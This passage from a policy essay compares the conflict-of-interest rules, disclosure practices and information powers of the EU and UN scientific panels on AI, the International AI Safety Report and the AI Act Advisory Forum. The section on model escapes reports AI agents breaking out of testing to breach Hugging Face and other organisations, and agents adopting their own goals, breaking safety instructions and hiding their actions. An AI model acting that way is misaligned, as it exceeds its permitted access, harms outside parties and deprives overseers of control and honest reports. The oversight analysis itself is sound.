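| EU scientific panel | Barred during their term | Can ask the Commission to demand it |
| UN scientific panel | Can be members | Only what companies volunteer |
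| *International AI Safety Report* | Can comment on drafts | Only what companies volunteer |
| AI Act Advisory Forum | Can be members | Only what companies or officials share |

### The EU panel: no job or contract with a provider

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires an expert to be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models during the two-year term. The ban covers only ties that "could affect" the expert's independence. Without that limit, hardly anyone could serve, because even paying for a chatbot creates a contract with a provider. But officials must decide which contracts could affect an expert's independence.

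The definition of a tie covers providers of every kind of AI system, so the rule excludes an engineer at a medical-scanner firm as well as one at OpenAI. It doesn't mention shares, free computing power, or a grant that a company pays to the expert's university. Experts must declare such interests, and any relevant interests of their close family, if someone could reasonably think these interests compromised the expert. They must update the declaration when their circumstances change. The Commission publishes the declarations and can dismiss an expert who breaks the rules.

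The panel has no waiting period for people who have left a company. The 60 members listed by the European Commission include Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who both used to work for OpenAI. Another member, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested OpenAI's models before release. A panel on advanced AI needs people with this kind of experience, but a tester depends on developers for access to the next model and so has a stake in staying on good terms with them.

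The rule also applies only to AI providers, so a person who works for a group campaigning for strict regulation can join. The city manager in Cambridge had tried to keep both sides off his board. The Commission's narrower rule is defensible because a campaigner has no product launch to lose, but under it "independent" means independent of the industry rather than neutral.

The Commission appointed the panel in June 2026. Most members are academics, and the chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. At their first in-person meeting, on 23 November, the members discussed work on testing methods, cyberattacks, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

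The panel's main power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 of the *EU AI Act*. It can do this when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the Act's systemic-risk category. More than half of all members must vote for an alert, which means at least 31 if all 60 places are filled. The panel can't compel anyone to act on an alert, but the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to investigate or close the matter.

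Companies can still give the panel information. If three members ask, the chair can have officials organise a hearing, and the Commission must publish who took part and what they concluded. This is a clear improvement on the code of practice workshops, whose minutes reportedly never reached the other participants.

### The UN panel: company employees as members

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February. *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* says that ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended 40 for three-year terms, taking account of expertise, region, gender and governments' nominations.

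Members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Working for an AI company is not a bar. The biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members* show that six of the 40 have posts at sizeable technology companies or AI developers:

- Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya.
- Joëlle Barral leads research at Google DeepMind.
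- Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta.
- Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce.
- Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian state-controlled bank that develops AI models.
- Román Orús is co-founder and chief scientific officer of Multiverse Computing, a Spanish AI firm.

Five more members have founded or run other technology businesses, including Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba's cloud division. The EU's rule would almost certainly exclude the first five people on the list, and probably Orús too.

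Governments worried about panel members' ties to other governments as well as to companies. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over Russia's nominee. Neznamov, the only Russian member, has ties to a developer and, as chair of Russia's national AI ethics commission, to the state.

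The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, in time for the UN Global Dialogue in Geneva. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained that the panel's report named the funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions, and that nobody had published the members' declarations. They accepted that this was not evidence of capture. But without the declarations, outsiders have only two-sentence biographies, which would not normally mention a research grant.

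They also noticed that the report warned about developers assessing their own systems but relied heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. This problem would remain even if every member with a company post resigned, because the remaining professors would still have to use the same benchmark scores.

### How many times had models escaped?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both panels discussed the subject.

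The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devoted its first thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), to the Hugging Face breach. The panel blamed neglected cybersecurity first, but was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring either.

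Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected that the panel had treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. The criticism is partly unfair, since the panel did point to poor security. But a developer would be more comfortable with a finding that its model misbehaved than with one that the company failed to secure it. Members' industry ties don't explain the panel's emphasis on misalignment very well, because its co-chair Yoshua Bengio had been warning about misaligned AI for years, and the company employees on the panel worked for OpenAI's competitors, which might have welcomed a harsher verdict. The panel's announcement mentions no recusals, in which a member steps aside from a particular subject.

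Nobody outside the companies could say how many similar escapes there had been. The UN panel has no legal power to request that information, but the EU's AI Office does. The office used that power after judging that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of reporting by Euronews.

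The EU panel held a special meeting about the incidents on 9 October and then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests. The companies had to report every case of a model breaching containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result. Uuk says the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

The companies had replied by 6 December. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month, with fines of up to 3% of annual sales. The Commission has not published the number of escapes, and its account of the panel's November meeting doesn't mention members seeing the replies.

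The panel got its question asked, which the UN panel could not do, but it may not get an answer it can use. The legal basis for asking may also be weak. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. And no legal power can make a company hand over a record of an escape it failed to notice.

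In this case the AI Office was already asking its own questions. The procedure is slower when the panel wants data that officials haven't requested. The expert leading the task needs the support of a third of the members, or 20 of 60, and must show that the work can't be done without the data. The AI Office then weighs the request against the company's trade secrets and can refuse it. If the data arrives, only the lead expert and up to two contributors may see it. An alert based on confidential records could therefore need 31 votes even though at most three of the voters had read the evidence.

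### The International AI Safety Report: companies as reviewers

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at the Bletchley summit in 2023. Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. A team of researchers writes the text. An advisory panel nominated by about 30 governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN comments on drafts. Outside reviewers also comment, including civil-society groups and staff at developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

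The writers have full discretion over the content, so they can reject a company's comment just as they can anyone else's. This is close to ordinary scientific peer review, and it's an easy way to catch mistakes. For example, an engineer who sees that a draft describes a training method wrongly can tell the writers.

Readers can see which organisations reviewed the report, but not what each one asked for. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, publishes reviewers' comments and its authors' replies. If the AI report did the same, readers could tell whether a company had corrected an error or persuaded the writers to soften a claim.

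Letting companies review drafts also doesn't make them reveal anything. Work on the first full edition ended on 5 December 2024. Later that month OpenAI released early test results for o3, which did much better than earlier models on several difficult tests. Bengio had to add a note about it before publication in January. OpenAI knew more than the writers about how quickly the field was moving, and it decided when they would find out.

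Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, is a member of the EU panel, and was one of the chairs of the EU code of practice. He is an eminent scientist and an obvious choice for each job, but a government that consults all three bodies may think it has three independent opinions when they overlap a good deal. Tucker and colleagues made a related complaint that the emphasis on catastrophic risk in the UN panel's preliminary report resembled the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. Excluding companies does not make the bodies more independent of one another or keep members' research interests from shaping their reports.

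### The Advisory Forum: late, and open to companies

The AI Act's Advisory Forum includes companies, start-ups, academics and civil-society groups. Applications closed in September 2025, and seven months later the Commission still hadn't named the members. In a letter to the head of the AI Office, published as Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, 30 organisations and five individual researchers complained that officials had not given them a clear timetable.

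ECNL's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026) reports that the AI Omnibus, the package that postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk duties, was discussed in "Reality Checks" with a small group made up mainly of industry representatives. The Advisory Forum did not meet until 19 June 2026, the month the package received final approval, so its members had no realistic chance to influence the package.

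The EU AI Act Advisory Forum has 174 members chosen from more than 700 applicants, plus five permanent members: the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, its cybersecurity agency and three standards bodies (FRA, 2026). In *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), ECNL points out that only 36 of the 174, about a fifth, represent registered non-profits, and asks whether the Forum will become another lobbying channel. The figure is a rough guide to how many members represent the public interest, because trade associations often register as non-profits, and some university members who care about the public interest may not be among the 36.

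According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, the Forum adopted rules of procedure and elected its co-chairs on 16 November. Members discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for advice, and the leaders of the scientific panel came to explain the panel's work.

Having both bodies makes it easier to justify the panel's strict rule. A company that can't put an employee on the panel can still argue in the Forum that a requirement is too expensive, and a consumer group there can disagree. This justification holds only if the Forum exists when the decisions are made.

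### How much of the field has ties to companies

A ban on current employees is workable, since the Commission found 60 experts who satisfied it. It did so even though it reserved at least 48 places for nationals of the EU and three neighbouring countries, which left at most 12 for everyone else, including the Americans and Britons who make up much of the field.

A ban on all industry ties would exclude many AI academics. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla looked at AI faculty at four leading North American universities. Of those whose funding they could trace, more than half had received money from large technology companies. The study included funding from any point in a career, so a small award from ten years ago counted the same as a grant paying for a whole laboratory. The result is a reasonable estimate of how many people a very strict rule would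 exclude, but not of how many are biased.

Jobs and computing power follow the same pattern. In *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson (2023) found that roughly 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Companies built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021. A student who wants to work on such models will probably need a job at a company or its permission. A supervisor who takes no money from the company may still worry that criticising it will harm the student's prospects, and declaration forms don't cover that concern.

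### Bars, waiting periods, recusal and disclosure

*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) argues that technology companies need to take part because they control most of the frontier models, data and computing power. That argument is about the Global Dialogue, a political discussion, and it is weaker for a scientific panel. A Google DeepMind researcher who joins the UN panel in a personal capacity must still keep Google's secrets. The panel gains the researcher's general expertise, which is valuable, but not the test results that only Google has.

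A total bar on current employees therefore loses less information than it seems to, especially where officials can demand documents, as they can in the EU. The UN panel has no such power, so it would lose more by excluding insiders, who at least know which questions to ask. But it could get much of their help by questioning them as witnesses, and its rules already allow it to consult outside experts informally.

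Waiting periods apply to people who have recently left a company. The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the EU, generally restricts experts for three years after they stop working for a drug company. AI changes a lot in three years. Someone who left a developer in December 2023 left before the first "reasoning" models came out, and has no inside experience of the agents that caused the trouble in 2026. A shorter wait of perhaps a year, combined with a duty to sell any shares, would keep more up-to-date expertise on the panel.

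Requiring experts to wait after serving on a panel before joining an AI company would not exclude anyone with industry experience from the panel. The EU's independence rule applies only during the term, so an expert could advise on OpenAI in May, leave the panel, and join the company in June. But good candidates might refuse to serve, because many of the field's best jobs are at AI companies.

Recusal is more flexible. The EU already considers conflicts when it picks the two or three experts for each task, and with 60 members it can easily pick someone else. Recusal is harder to use in votes, because an alert needs a majority of all members. If 15 stepped aside because they had tested the model in question, an alert would need 31 of the remaining 45 votes, or 69%. Unless the panel's rules of procedure deal with this, recusals would make it harder to issue an alert. On the UN panel, employees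 of Google, Meta and Microsoft would have to step aside from much of the most important work, because almost any finding about frontier AI affects their companies.

Disclosure is popular because it excludes nobody, but it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of jars of coins from a distance, with help from advisers who had seen the jars up close. Advisers paid for accurate estimates suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the estimate was too high suggested about $20, and about $24 when they also had to disclose this incentive, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised did not discount the advice nearly enough.

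The effect is probably smaller on a public panel, where scientists have reputations to protect and colleagues who can contradict them. But the experiment is a good reason not to rely on disclosure alone, because somebody has to read the declarations and act on them. Tucker and colleagues suggest a standing committee with recusal rules. They also describe three existing practices. The medicines agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings, and the IPCC keeps declarations confidential but has a committee review them.

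The UN panel's members have already had to disclose their interests to the UN, so publishing the declarations would require little extra work. It would also let other scientists point out anything a member had left out.
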